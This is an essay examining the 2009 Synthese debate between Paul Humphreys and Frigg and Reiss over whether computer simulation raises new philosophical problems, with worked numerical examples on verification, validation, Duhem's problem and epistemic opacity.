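# Paul Humphreys' "The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods" and the exchange with Frigg and Reiss

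## What the two papers disagree about

A computer simulation is a program that works out, in small steps, how a mathematical model behaves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013), scientists first used simulations in meteorology and nuclear physics just after the Second World War, and now use them in many other fields, including astrophysics and epidemiology. By the 1990s some philosophers held that simulation was different enough from earlier ways of doing science to need a different philosophy of science. In 2009 the journal Synthese printed two papers on whether they were right. Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss, in *The Philosophy of Simulation*, argued that simulations raise few if any new philosophical problems. Paul Humphreys (1950–2022), a University of Virginia philosopher whose views they criticised, replied in *The philosophical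 novelty of computer simulation methods* (2008) that computational methods push humans away from the centre of knowledge, where philosophers of science had nearly always placed them.

### A planet, one step at a time

One of Humphreys' examples is the orbit of a planet. Suppose a planet circles the sun at a distance of one astronomical unit (AU), which is roughly the distance of the earth. Newton's law of gravitation gives the planet's acceleration a at any position r, measured from the sun:

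a = −GM r / |r|³

Here M is the sun's mass and G is the gravitational constant. The law gives no position for next week directly. The program gets there by taking a short time step Δt and repeating two sums:

new velocity = old velocity + a × Δt
new position = old position + new velocity × Δt

In units of AU and years, GM is about 39.48, and a planet on this circle moves at 6.283 AU per year. The program starts the planet at (1, 0), moving along the second axis, and takes a step of one hundredth of a year. The planet gains a velocity of −0.395 AU per year along the first axis and lands at (0.9961, 0.0628). Its true position on the circle at that time is (0.9980, 0.0628), so it is already about 0.002 AU off after one step. The program then computes the acceleration at the new point and steps again. Covering the same hundredth of a year in ten smaller steps reduces the error to roughly a tenth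 but takes ten times as much computation.

We can check the answer here because a lone planet's orbit has an analytic solution, meaning a formula in known functions (for a circle, a cosine and a sine). Analytic methods generally fail when three bodies pull on one another, and Grüne-Yanoff and Weirich (2010) use that case in *The Philosophy and Epistemology of Simulation* as their example of a calculation that needs the computer.

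People use the word "simulation" for two things, which Frigg and Reiss separate. In the narrow sense it is the use of a computer to solve, or at least explore, equations that analytic methods cannot handle. In the broad sense it is the whole process of building, using and justifying a model whose mathematics is analytically intractable. (The lone planet fails both definitions, strictly speaking. Scientists simulate solvable models too, so these are working definitions.)

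A more complicated orbit shows why the difference between the narrow and broad senses of simulation matters. Durán (2019), in *Computer simulations in science and engineering*, describes a program by M. M. Woolfson and G. J. Pert that follows a moon about the size of Neptune's Triton around a planet of roughly Jupiter's mass. The planet's pull stretches and relaxes the moon on every orbit, which turns some orbital energy into heat, so the orbit shrinks. The moon's angular momentum stays the same, which keeps a(1 − e²) constant, where a is half the long axis of the orbit and e is its eccentricity, or departure from a circle. As a falls, e must fall too, and the orbit becomes more circular. Woolfson and Pert represent the moon by three point masses joined by springs that lose energy as they flex. They start the orbit with an eccentricity of 0.6 and calculate the motion in time steps that are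 initially ten seconds long. Calculating these steps is simulation in the narrow sense. The broad sense also includes choosing to represent the moon by three masses and springs, and justifying that choice. Frigg and Reiss use the broad sense for most of their paper because many of the claims they doubt are about how people build such models.

### The claim and the doubt

Humphreys had set out his position in a book, *Extending Ourselves: Computational Science, Empiricism, and Scientific Method* (2004). His main analogy is that computers extend the mathematics people can do, much as telescopes extend the senses. Paul Thagard summarises the argument in a review of the book. Physical scientists need tractable mathematics to get from a theory to its applications, the calculations are now often too complex for people to do alone, and simulation lets scientists idealise their models less. Humphreys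 went on to argue that standard accounts of how theory applies to the world had become "inappropriate" for the new methods, and that neither of the views of theories that philosophers favour (as sets of sentences or as families of models) captures what simulations do. He also introduced epistemic opacity, the idea that a computation can run too fast for anyone to follow in detail.

Frigg and Reiss fully accept that simulation matters to science. They themselves compare simulations to microscopes and telescopes, and they agree with Humphreys that computational science is "a significant and permanent addition to the methods of science". They explain this by saying that modellers mostly tailor a model to mathematics they already know how to handle, so more tractable mathematics makes more models possible. They also allow that simulations raise new problems, though they class most of these as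 mathematical or psychological. But they doubt that new science implies new philosophy. As Durán describes their diagnosis, philosophers had been assuming that scientific novelty justifies claims of philosophical novelty.

They find four claims in the literature:

- **Metaphysical.** Simulations create a kind of parallel world, in which scientists can experiment under better conditions than the real one offers. The main quotation comes from the historian Peter Galison, who wrote in 1996 about the Monte Carlo method (calculation by random sampling) and its part in the design of the first hydrogen bomb.
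- **Epistemic.** Simulations demand a new account of how results earn our belief. Here the chief target is the philosopher Eric Winsberg.
- **Semantic.** Simulations demand a new analysis of how models and theories relate to concrete phenomena. This one they draw from Humphreys.
- **Methodological.** Simulating is a *sui generis* activity, one of its own kind, that lies "in between" theorising and experimenting. The physicist Fritz Rohrlich, Sergio Sismondo and Humphreys had all written something of the sort.

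No single author held all four claims, which makes Frigg and Reiss's paper slightly awkward to answer. Humphreys answers only for himself. He also widens the subject from simulation to computational science, meaning all science done with computational methods. Most of his reply addresses the epistemic and semantic claims. He gives up the metaphysical claim and half of the methodological one.

### A reply to a draft

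Frigg and Reiss (2007) dated their preprint July 2007 and deposited it that September. *Synthese* received Humphreys' reply on 5 December 2007, accepted it in October 2008 and put it online in November. Both papers appeared in 2009, on consecutive pages of volume 169, issue 3. The issue came out of a conference in Paris in June 2006. Frigg, Hartmann and Imbert (2009) guest-edited it under the title *Models and simulations*, so Frigg was an editor of the issue that carried his own paper.

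Humphreys' references to Frigg and Reiss's paper do not quite match the preprint. He says he is answering "A Critical Look at the Philosophy of Simulation", a title the preprint does not have, although his reference list gives the final title. He quotes Frigg and Reiss as writing that approximations and idealisations belong to "all science", where the preprint has "many parts of science". He also cites page 10 for a passage that is on page 18 of the preprint.

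Stephan Hartmann had defined a simulation as the imitation of one process by another. Frigg and Reiss set this definition aside because, they said, the philosophers they were discussing did not use it. Humphreys calls the remark "startling", since he had defended a version of the definition in 2004. But in Frigg and Reiss's preprint, the remark includes the parenthetical "or only an altered version of it", which is missing from his quotation. They also thank Humphreys for comments on earlier drafts, so most likely he wrote his reply to a draft and they revised at least this sentence after hearing from him. The difference does not affect the main arguments, but a reader comparing the papers will sometimes find Humphreys criticizing wording that has since been changed.

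*Synthese* published a one-page erratum to Frigg and Reiss's paper in 2011, and Humphreys reprinted his reply in his *Philosophical Papers* in 2019. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of the novelty debate, revised in February 2026, includes an answer from Winsberg but no reply from Frigg or Reiss.

### Parallel worlds

Frigg and Reiss begin by giving the extravagant-sounding talk of parallel worlds a plain meaning. A scientist who runs a simulation studies one system, the proximate system, to learn about another, the target system. She first establishes a conclusion about the proximate system and then applies it to the target. During the first step, it is fair to say that she is exploring another world. They call this analysis crude but entirely correct.

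Frigg and Reiss object that scientists everywhere study one system to draw conclusions about another. Doctors treat a small group of patients in a clinical trial and draw conclusions about the general population. Researchers experiment on mice to find out whether smoking causes cancer in humans. Engineers test a scale model of a wing in a wind tunnel to learn how the real wing will behave in flight. Frigg and Reiss stress that the two systems differ in type, so this inference is harder than ordinary induction, which goes from some members of a class to others of the same class. The mice and the wing illustrate this better than the clinical trial, whose patients belong to the population in question. Many laboratory systems are also as artificial as anything in a computer. Geneticists breed special strains of fruit fly, chemists work with purified substances, and experimental economists arrange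 incentives so that their subjects act only from greed.

Throughout their paper, Frigg and Reiss take each feature that supposedly sets simulation apart and look for it in older science. This kind of argument is only as strong as the match between the two. Here the match is good, because reasoning by proxy is such a general practice. Humphreys concedes at once that their claim is "essentially correct", and he never held the metaphysical view himself. Galison may not have held it either, in the form they refute. The passage they quote from him describes how physicists came to treat a calculating technique as a place to do experiments, and it locates that practice "nowhere and everywhere" on the usual map of methods. This is closer to the fourth claim than to the first.

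### In between theory and experiment

What does it mean for one activity to lie between two others? Frigg and Reiss try three readings.

Taken literally, the phrase requires a scale on which simulations, theories and experiments can all be placed, as topaz lies between apatite and diamond in hardness. The scale might be reliability, informativeness or fruitfulness. Frigg and Reiss examine reliability, roughly how often a procedure gives successful results. They know of one argument for such a ranking, from the economist and historian Mary Morgan. She held that inferences are safer when the system under study is made of the same stuff as the target. In one of her examples, researchers cut cow bone into very thin slices, photographed them, assembled the images into a three-dimensional digital bone and experimented on that. She suggested that the digital bone keeps enough of the real one for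 the results to apply to the real bone.

Frigg and Reiss reply that the bone example is not a typical simulation, as Morgan herself says; climate models, for example, are not built from slices of atmosphere. They also argue that sharing a material guarantees little. A wind tunnel contains real air, but its walls create turbulence that distorts the flow past the model, and a well-calibrated simulation can do as well or better. The philosopher Max Black remarked in 1962 that a model of a uranium bomb will not explode if it is too small. Conversely, the stability of the human ankle depends almost wholly on the geometry of the joint, so a simple mechanical model that ignores what bone is made of gives predictions that clinical data confirm well. Although these cases still allow a ranking by material within one field and for one purpose, they refute any general one. Frigg and Reiss state that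 the same conclusion holds for informativeness and fruitfulness but, for lack of space, do not argue for it.

The second reading is the metaphor that simulations are hybrids, as a mermaid is part woman and part fish. They resemble theory in developing ideas and having a non-material object of study, and experiment in involving tinkering, tacit knowledge, tracking down errors and the need to condense a huge output of data. Frigg and Reiss agree but deny that this is new, because thought experiments and ordinary mathematical models are also hybrids. This time, the parallel they need is only partial. They show that thought experiments involve controlled variation, tinkering and the control of errors, but they do not show that a thought experiment produces more data than its author can read, and it plainly does not. Whether that difference is philosophically interesting is a separate question.

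On the third reading, which is also a metaphor, simulations are mediators, like an estate agent between a buyer and a seller. Frigg and Reiss agree that simulations often mediate between theories and observations. Philosophers had already said the same of scientific models in general, and later of experiments.

Humphreys had a stake in this question because, in a 1993 paper, he had called numerical experimentation a new kind of scientific method, "intermediate in kind" between experiment and analytic theory. In his reply he says that such claims are "best interpreted metaphorically". He takes them to indicate that simulations often use elements of theory in their underlying models and that scientists can use simulations in ways analogous to experiments. This explanation drops the word "kind" and roughly repeats the mermaid comparison, which Frigg and Reiss had already accepted.

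The fourth claim said that simulation lies between theory and experiment and that it is "sui generis". These ideas are in tension, because something that lies between two others is a sort of mixture, not a thing of its own kind. Humphreys drops the first idea and keeps the second. He argues that computational science needs an epistemology that does not centre on humans and a new account of how scientists apply theories. He adds that computers made nearly all of complexity theory possible, and that universities now teach computational physics, chemistry and biology in separate courses because the methods differ from those taught in theory classes and laboratory sessions. The courses are good evidence that the science is new, but nobody disputes that, so his philosophical case for "sui generis" depends on the epistemic and semantic claims.

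Later writers have mostly agreed with Humphreys in rejecting the middle position. Grüne-Yanoff and Weirich conclude that several features distinguish simulations from both models and experiments and make them "novel scientific tools", a conclusion Frigg and Reiss could accept as it stands. Durán, in a 2024 work quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls simulation "a scientific methodology in its own right" and rejects the view that it is merely an intermediate.

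### What would count as philosophical, and as new

Two people can agree on every fact about simulation and still disagree about whether it is philosophically novel, if they use different standards for "philosophical" and "new". Humphreys recognizes this. To show that a problem is philosophical, he can only draw parallels with problems that everyone already accepts as philosophical. He admits that this method is imperfect, because a really new problem might differ in kind from all the earlier ones. He lets the reader judge whether the problems are new, but warns that nothing in philosophy is ever entirely new, since any position can be traced back to earlier ones.

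Humphreys faces a difficulty here. The more closely a new problem parallels an old one, the surer we can be that it is philosophical, but the easier it becomes for Frigg and Reiss to call it a variant of the old one. Humphreys mentions two related subjects, computer-assisted proof and instruments such as radio telescopes, whose output needs further machine processing before a person can use it. He says that the philosophical issues about computational science are connected with these subjects but do not reduce to them. He may well be right, but he needs an argument in each case, and the parallels alone cannot provide one.

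Frigg and Reiss's position is no stronger, because they sort the specific problems of simulation into mathematical, psychological and philosophical ones without saying how. Humphreys makes the fair objection that mathematical results can have philosophical consequences, and cites non-Euclidean geometry and Gödel's incompleteness theorems. His remark about tracing paths also implies that if no variant of an old problem counts as new, hardly anything in philosophy has been new for a very long time.

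Near the end of their paper, Frigg and Reiss say what would change their minds. Until recently, modellers mostly replaced non-linear equations with linear ones, and fitting a linear equation to the world takes certain idealisations. The non-linear equations that computers can handle may need a different sort. If someone could say what the two sorts are and how they differ, Frigg and Reiss would count that as something new for philosophy of science, but they had found no such account in the literature. So although they never state it as a standard, they require simulation to change the content of a philosophical problem, not just supply another instance of it.

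Ten years later, Durán offered a less demanding standard. He shares the doubt that a new method could force anyone to rewrite the philosophy of science, but he thinks that demand is too high. For him, we establish simulation's philosophical novelty if we can "reconstruct and give new meaning to old philosophical problems" in light of it. Simulation could be novel either by raising questions that the standard treatments don't cover, which is how he reads Humphreys, or by challenging established ideas and taking old debates in new directions, which is his own approach.

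Durán's standard is too easy to meet to be a useful test in this dispute. Frigg and Reiss want philosophers to use simulation to advance existing debates about modelling, idealisation and the step from a studied system to the world outside. Anyone who did that well would give old problems new meaning and so, by Durán's standard, establish the novelty that Frigg and Reiss deny. The disagreement would disappear even though nobody had changed their mind about simulation. The microscope would also meet the standard, because it renewed debate about what counts as observing something, and so would the clinical trial.

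A stricter test is whether the accepted answers to the old problem still work for simulation. Durán's three examples vary in how well they meet it. He argues that a simulation combines many models into one "super-model", and that only the combination represents the target. He also argues that a simulation first explains its own results, before any phenomenon in the world. But an experimenter also has to account for an instrument's reading before using it to explain anything else, so this second case looks familiar. His point about abstraction is stronger. Philosophers usually treat abstraction as leaving details out, whereas programmers hide details from the user while keeping them at work in the model. If that is right, the usual definition needs amending, although tables of logarithms also hid their working from the people who relied on them.

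The claim that simulations create parallel worlds fails the stricter test outright. So does the claim that simulation lies between theory and experiment, on any reading that Humphreys still defends. The best early candidate for a new problem comes from the sceptics, Frigg and Reiss. When a simulation disagrees with the data, the fault may lie in the model or in the computation, and they concede that here "there is indeed a new problem", one that models with analytic solutions do not have.

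## Whether checking a simulation raises a new problem of justification

That concession is surprising, because Frigg and Reiss had an argument that seems to leave no room for a new problem:

1. We can trust a simulation's result if the computed solution is close to the true solution of the model's equations and the model represents the target system well enough.
2. Whether the computed solution is close enough is a mathematical question, once we have decided how close it needs to be.
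3. Whether the model represents its target is a serious question, but it arises for every model, including those that people solve on paper.
4. The two questions are independent of each other.
5. So simulation adds no new philosophical problem about what justifies our trust.

Engineers call checking the solution *verification* and checking the model *validation*. Frigg and Reiss use an example from pure mathematics to show that the two are independent. Computers played a crucial role in classifying the finite simple groups. The calculations had to be right, but there was no target system to represent.

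### Downward, autonomous and motley

Frigg and Reiss's main target, Winsberg, thought three features set the justification of simulations apart. It is *downward* because modellers start from an accepted theory and work down to a particular case, whereas philosophers had mostly studied how evidence supports theories. It is *autonomous* because scientists simulate where data are scarce, so they cannot justify the result by comparison with observation alone. It is *motley* because the result also depends on approximations, programming tricks, hardware and sometimes assumptions that contradict the theory.

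Frigg and Reiss reply that ordinary models share all three features. Nancy Cartwright argued in the early 1980s that scientists cannot mechanically derive a model from a theory, and Mary Morgan and Margaret Morrison made this a central theme of a book in 1999. The liquid-drop model of the atomic nucleus contains fudge factors even though physicists can work it out on paper. The features also do not justify anything by themselves, since real-business-cycle models in economics have all three and economists do not generally regard their results as reliable.

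Winsberg told Frigg and Reiss that he had instead meant that any future account of why we trust simulations must explain these features. They agree, but think we need such an account for complex models in general. They also credit him with noticing that philosophers had hardly asked what makes such models credible.

### A wrong model with the right answer

An invented example shows how the two questions get tangled. Suppose a quantity y starts at 1 and really falls to 0.25 after one unit of time. A modeller wrongly believes that it obeys

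dy/dt = −y

which means that y always shrinks at a rate equal to its current size. The exact solution of this equation after one unit of time is about 0.368, so the model is badly wrong. But the modeller uses Euler's method, which treats the rate of change as constant during each step. With two steps of 0.5 she gets

first step: 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5
second step: 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

This matches the measurement exactly. If she takes ten steps of 0.1 instead, each step multiplies y by 0.9 and the result is 0.349. That is much closer to the true solution of her equation but much further from the data.

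The physicist Pierre Duhem argued that an experiment always tests a hypothesis together with other assumptions, such as those about how the instruments work. In the example, the measurement tests the equation and the calculation together. A modeller who sees only 0.349 cannot tell which of them is wrong, and one who sees only 0.25 has no reason to suspect an error.

More measurements may not help her. If the quantity really halves every half unit of time, the program with steps of 0.5 will match it at every step. But the program can give wrong answers when she uses it for something new. If she adds a steady inflow of one unit of y per unit of time, the true level settles at about 0.72, while the program's settles at 1. Frigg and Reiss argue more generally that if a simulation works because errors cancel, we don't know why it works, and it is risky to extend it to cases without data, which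 are usually the cases people build simulations for.

Frigg and Reiss therefore concede only that Duhem's problem is new to scientific modelling, since models with analytic solutions do not face it. The problem itself is old, so in their view simulation raises no new philosophical problem.

Even this may overstate the computer's role, because the same version of Duhem's problem arose in calculations done by hand. In 1747 the mathematician Alexis Clairaut calculated from Newton's law of gravity that the moon's closest point to the earth should move around the orbit at about half the observed rate, and he proposed amending the law. Two years later he found that the error came from his approximation to equations he could not solve exactly. Computers have made the problem far more common.

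### Winsberg's replies

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Winsberg first replies that simulation is novel because all three features occur at once. This has some force against Frigg and Reiss, because most of their evidence concerns one feature at a time. For instance, the liquid-drop model is motley, but physicists fit it to measured nuclear masses, so it is hardly autonomous. The business-cycle models have all three features, but economists solve them by numerical approximation, so they look like simulations themselves.

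Still, Arthur Eddington's work in the 1920s is an older candidate. He modelled the interiors of stars from known physics, with drastic simplifications and no way to observe the inside of a star. Wendy Parker has also pointed out that the three features suit simulations based on physical theory. Many social scientists simulate individual agents without any established theory to start from. So the combination probably occurs outside computer simulation, and some simulations lack it.

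His other reply is that nobody can separate verification from validation in practice. Mathematicians can rarely prove that a complex non-linear model's output is close to the true solution, so modellers test the model and the calculation jointly against known facts. The equations are a compromise between what best describes the target and what a computer can handle, and modellers sometimes choose them to offset computing errors. The encyclopedia's example is the Arakawa operator, part of a scheme for calculating fluid motion over long periods, which it takes from Lenhard's *Computer Simulation* (2007), a study of climate models.

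Frigg and Reiss had anticipated part of this. They agree that checking the calculation and checking the model are not separate activities in practice, but maintain that they address separate questions. If a simulation fails to reproduce a pattern in the data, the modeller needs to know whether to repair the calculation or the model, because the repairs differ. The 2019 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry grants that the distinction is useful, and adds that nobody had argued otherwise. But it disputes the premise that closeness to the true solution is a "purely mathematical question", because in practice mathematics alone cannot settle it.

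The dispute is about justification, so the kind of evidence matters, even if a question stays mathematical whatever evidence we use to answer it. Suppose the best reason to think that a program solves its equations correctly is that its output resembles the weather. Then observations of the weather support a mathematical claim, but only if the equations describe the weather correctly. This problem doesn't arise for models with analytic solutions. Winsberg has the stronger argument on this point.

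The practice of offsetting errors is more damaging, because it challenges the premise that our trust rests on the two questions at all. Suppose the modeller in the example knows that her errors offset each other and keeps her two large steps on purpose. Her computed solution is not close to the true solution of her equation, and the equation does not represent the target. The two questions are distinct and have clear answers, yet the result is correct and she has some reason to rely on it.

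Frigg and Reiss could say that her real model is now the rule "halve y every half unit of time", which the computer solves exactly and which fits the data. That would save their argument, but the halving rule doesn't come from a theory, and modellers often trust an equation because it comes from a good one. Frigg and Reiss themselves ask how a model keeps its theoretical credentials when modellers transform its equations for the computer. They call this question important, novel and specific to simulation, although they class it with the general problems of complex models. They say Winsberg accepts that classification, so the two sides are closer on this point than their conclusions suggest.

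The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, which Winsberg revised with Ramón Alvarado, keeps both replies and the verdict that Frigg and Reiss's argument fails, but drops the remark that the distinction is useful. That verdict comes from Winsberg, who is a party to the dispute. Both versions of the entry present Frigg and Reiss as denying that simulation could raise any new epistemological issue, which overlooks their concession about Duhem's problem.

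### How far modellers can separate the two

Morrison thought Winsberg underrated the mathematics of verification. Jebeile and Ardourel set out her case and add to it in *Verification & Validation of Simulations against Holism* (2019). One verification technique is the method of manufactured solutions, in which the modeller picks a solution and then alters the equation to have that solution. To test a program for dy/dt = −y, the modeller might choose y = t², add 2t + t² to the right-hand side and check that the program returns t².

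Another technique is to shrink the steps and check whether the answers converge. In the Euler example, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps give 0.250, 0.316, 0.344 and 0.356. The gaps roughly halve each time, so even without knowing the exact solution, the modeller can estimate a limit of about 0.37 and see that her perfect fit was an accident.

By the Lax theorem, a consistent linear scheme converges to the true solution exactly when it is stable. A scheme is consistent if the error made in a single step vanishes as the steps shrink, and stable if the computed values stay within bounds. But Winsberg's claim was about complex non-linear models, which the theorem does not cover.

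Jebeile and Ardourel place more hope in formal methods, which use logic to prove that a program meets its specification. Their main case is ADCIRC, a non-linear model that the US Army Corps of Engineers uses to study storm surges from hurricanes. It divides the sea and coast into a mesh of more than 1.2 million triangles. John Baugh and Alper Altuntas used a logical analyser to check, for every case up to a set size, that such a mesh is properly connected and that its triangles switch correctly between wet and dry. In a survey of 283 people who work on modelling and simulation, 21.2% verified their models formally and 35.8% by systematic trial and error. Jebeile and Ardourel conclude that whether verification can be separated from validation depends on the field. It often can be in aerospace and defence, where safety requires it, while Winsberg is right about climate science. In *The Theory-Practice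 Gap in the Evaluation of Agent-Based Social Simulations*, Anzola (2023) argues that verification and validation do not match how social simulation modellers evaluate their work.

However, the evidence from formal methods is weaker than it looks. A well-formed mesh does not show that the computed water levels are close to the true solution. The two-step Euler program would also pass formal verification, because it does exactly what its author specified. Shrinking the steps exposes the error, but for large non-linear models that test takes a lot of computation and is often inconclusive. So Winsberg's difficulty remains for many of the simulations he had in mind, though it is a matter of degree.

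### What Humphreys adds

Humphreys accepts that approximations and idealisations occur throughout science, but he asks for a list of what is specific to simulation. His own list includes the limits that computing power puts on models, the difficulty of extending a model when much of its code is in old software, the choice of finite elements (the small pieces into which a program divides a region), and the authority that research teams must delegate to programmers.

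His worked example is from quantum chemistry. Quantum mechanics supplies the equations for the energy levels of molecules, but chemists can calculate the levels directly from the theory only for the smallest molecules. Even for hydrogen, simple models need dozens of extra terms to give accurate predictions. The Hartree–Fock method treats each electron as moving in the average field of the others. The chemist guesses the electrons' states, works out the average field they produce, solves for new states in that field and repeats until the states stop changing. Humphreys argues that the choice of approximations here is inseparable from what chemists can calculate.

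He is right, and this supports Winsberg's claim that modellers do not choose their equations purely for accuracy. But it doesn't show that the situation is new, because Douglas Hartree published the original method in 1928, before there were electronic computers.

The items on the list differ in philosophical interest. Choosing finite elements is mainly a matter for numerical analysis. Old code can bear on justification if nobody remembers why a correction is there. In *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity* (2018), Lenhard argues that tuning and makeshift fixes gradually make the parts of a simulation inseparable, so that scientists can no longer test them one at a time. This is a version of Duhem's problem that gets worse as the program ages. Relying on programmers raises a question about trust in other people's expertise, which philosophers already study, so any novelty here would have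 to come from the opacity of the computation itself.

### The sceptics' own test

Frigg and Reiss's test was to explain how the idealisations in non-linear models differ from those in linear ones. Humphreys' Hartree–Fock example does not meet it, because he links the approximations to computing limits without comparing the two kinds of idealisation. The 2019 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry offers another candidate. Scientists can formulate the theory of fluids in terms of fixed points in space or moving parcels of fluid, and the choice affects which idealisations work well. But the fluid equations are non-linear in both cases, so the difference in idealisations comes from the formulation.

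Winsberg's work on fictions comes closer, with the example of artificial viscosity. The equations of fluid flow can produce shock waves much thinner than the computer's grid spacing, so modellers pretend that the fluid is far more viscous than it is, which spreads the shock over several grid cells. Linearising an equation removes terms to make it solvable, whereas artificial viscosity adds a term that modellers know to be false so that the program runs properly. Winsberg calls such a component a fiction because it is not a good enough guide to any part of the world, even though the whole model is meant to be a good enough guide.

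This is a real difference between two ways of idealising, and it arises in a non-linear model. But Winsberg does not claim that fictions occur only in simulations, and Adam Toon has objected that Winsberg's definition is too narrow. The need for artificial viscosity comes as much from the coarse grid as from the non-linear equations. To meet the test in full, someone would have to show that non-linear models generally need such devices and explain why linear ones do not.

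## Epistemic opacity and the displacement of human knowers

Humphreys rests little of his case on idealisation. His main argument is about who does the knowing in science:

1. Epistemology has almost always studied human knowledge, and philosophy of science has followed it.
2. Some sciences now rely on machines that surpass people at part of the work, so there are "superior, non-human, epistemic authorities".
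3. People still have to understand and evaluate what these machines produce.
4. So philosophy of science needs an account of how people can evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities, and an epistemology built only around humans cannot give one.

Humphreys calls the problem of evaluating such methods the *anthropocentric predicament*. He supports the first premise by citing the British empiricists, several of whom put the word "human" in the titles of their main books. He finds the same focus in the twentieth century, when the logical empiricists freed logic from psychology but most of them kept the human senses as the final authority. He allows a few exceptions, such as Karl Popper's theory of knowledge without a knowing subject.

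Humphreys distinguishes the predicament from the old problem of how we can understand the world from a human point of view. He argues that the old problem concerned representations suited to human minds, whereas people build simulations partly to suit the computer.

Humphreys' second premise needs more support than he gives it. A pocket calculator is better than almost anyone at long division, yet nobody thinks it changed epistemology. His argument requires machines whose work people cannot check, so it depends mostly on opacity.

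Humphreys also distinguishes the *hybrid scenario*, in which machines do at least part of the science and people still have to deal with it, from the *automated scenario*, in which machines do all of it. He finds the automated scenario more interesting because philosophers could then ignore human cognitive limits. But he discusses only the hybrid scenario, because he expected science to stay hybrid in the near term.

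### Two definitions

A process is *epistemically opaque* to an agent X at a time t if and only if X does not know all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process at t. It is *essentially epistemically opaque* to X if and only if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all of those elements. Humphreys adds that what counts as relevant depends on the kind of process.

Plain opacity is common. A proof is opaque to a student who has not finished reading it, and it may stop being opaque when she does. Humphreys' claim to novelty therefore depends on essential opacity. He holds that nobody can examine and justify every element of the computation behind a simulation. Before the 1940s, he says, theoretical science could not automate the path from theory to application in a way that made parts of it completely inaccessible to humans. He thinks that many, perhaps all, of the special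 features of simulation result from this inaccessibility, and he complains that Frigg and Reiss do not mention it.

Whether a computation is "impossible" to check can depend on how many people check it. Suppose a machine performs 10¹⁸ operations in one second, and a person can check one operation per second without resting. Checking that one second of computing would take her about 32 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe. If eight billion people shared the work, they would finish in about four years.

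Checking such a computation is therefore impossible for one person given her nature, provided that a human lifespan is part of human nature. At one step per second, she could check only about 2.5 billion steps in eighty years. Humanity as a whole would need an enormous amount of labor to check one second of computing, but nothing in human nature rules it out. Humphreys does say that even a group of people could not "in practice" repeat or follow such computations. But his definition does not include "in practice", and that qualification makes the limit depend partly on available resources.

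It's also unclear whether the eight billion would *know* the computation. Each would have checked 125 million steps and would have to take the others' word for the rest. Social epistemology, the study of how knowledge depends on other people, deals with cases like this. Humphreys accepts the parallel but says the sources of opacity in computational science are "very different", without explaining how. A plausible difference is that somebody has checked each part of a long proof that mathematicians divide up, whereas nobody checks most steps of a simulation.

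Gaspard de Prony's work during the French Revolution supports this. He divided the calculation of huge mathematical tables among many human computers. In *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, Eric Schliesser points out that each of them could work without understanding the whole, but a master mathematician could in principle still check every step.

Counting operations can also exaggerate the problem. A program that adds the whole numbers from 1 to a billion performs about a billion additions, but anyone who knows the formula n(n + 1)/2 can check the answer in a minute. So a computation is beyond a person's ability to check only if it is long and has no such shortcut.

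### Patterns that appear only when the model runs

Humphreys illustrates opacity with agent-based simulations, in which many individuals interact by following simple rules. In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, for instance, two kinds of agent occupy a grid, and an agent moves if too few of its neighbours are of its own kind. Even if every agent would accept being in a local minority, the agents usually end up in large blocks of one kind.

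Humphreys lists four common features of these simulations:

- Large-scale patterns emerge when the simulation runs.
- The patterns would not appear without running it.
- Scientists need new large-scale descriptions to capture them.
- The details between the model and its output are inaccessible to human scientists.

Humphreys says that traditional modelling deals only with the need for new descriptions. The physicist Steven Weinberg gave an example of that need in 1987. If a computer followed every molecule in a glass of water, we would have a mountain of computer tape and no obvious way to find turbulence or temperature in it. Physicists already had those concepts from other theories, but in some agent-based models the simulation produces a new pattern. He connects such patterns with what the philosopher Mark Bedau calls *weak emergence*, meaning that they follow from the rules for the parts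 but we can derive them only by simulation.

However, Humphreys concedes in a footnote that people ran the first versions of Schelling's model, and of John Conway's Game of Life, by hand. The Game of Life takes place on a grid of live and dead cells. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three. All other cells are dead in the next generation. In a row of three live cells, the middle one has two live neighbours and survives, while the end ones have one each and die. The cells directly above and below the middle one have three each and come to life. The row becomes a column, and in the next generation it turns back into a row. A five-cell pattern called the glider reappears one cell further along the diagonal every four generations.

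Gliders aren't in the rules of the Game of Life. People found them by running the game and needed a new word for them. So the game has the first three features on the list even when someone plays it with counters on a board and can inspect every step. Only the inaccessible details need a computer. Humphreys replies in the same footnote that almost all contemporary simulations go far beyond the unaided human intellect, which is true but makes the difference one of size.

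Weak emergence helps to explain why the size of a computation matters. A formula can replace a billion additions, but not the steps that lead to a weakly emergent pattern.

### Is opacity just bad engineering?

In *Epistemic Opacity, Confirmation Holism and Technical Debt*, Julian Newman (2015) argues that Humphreys mistakes a fault in the software for a limit of the human mind. On Newman's view, a large program is opaque only if its developers failed to divide it into manageable components. Early shortcuts create "technical debt", which later leads to errors and extra maintenance.

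He draws on a study of a large commercial system that went through six releases in 17 years. Defects that spanned several components took more than 20 times as many changes to correct as defects in a single component, and were six to eight times more likely to survive into the next release. In *Data Quality Implications of Scientific Software Complexity* (2015), he concludes that scientists should never take simulation results "on trust". He argues that using opacity to justify a non-human-centred epistemology is self-defeating, because the argument conflicts with the practices that make software reliable.

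This is good advice, but it doesn't refute Humphreys. Newman says that checking every possible path through a program is "an impossible feat", and adds that well-designed software makes it unnecessary. So he agrees with Humphreys about what people cannot do, but disagrees about whether the unchecked steps are epistemically relevant. His evidence is also about the cost of repairing defects, which is not quite the same as opacity. Durán and Formanek (2018) further object in *Grounds for trust* that good software engineering creates some opacity of its own, because it includes hiding details, which Durán described as abstraction.

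### Trusting what nobody can check

Durán and Formanek treat a computation as a justification, like an argument with many steps, and identify two ways in which an agent can fail to know it. She may have no *access* to the steps, for example because the machine discards them too quickly. Or she may have access but be unable to *survey* them, that is, to check them all in a finite time suited to her abilities. They formally define an opaque process as one whose steps the agent cannot access "and" cannot survey, but their argument requires "or", since an agent with access to every step may still be unable to check them all.

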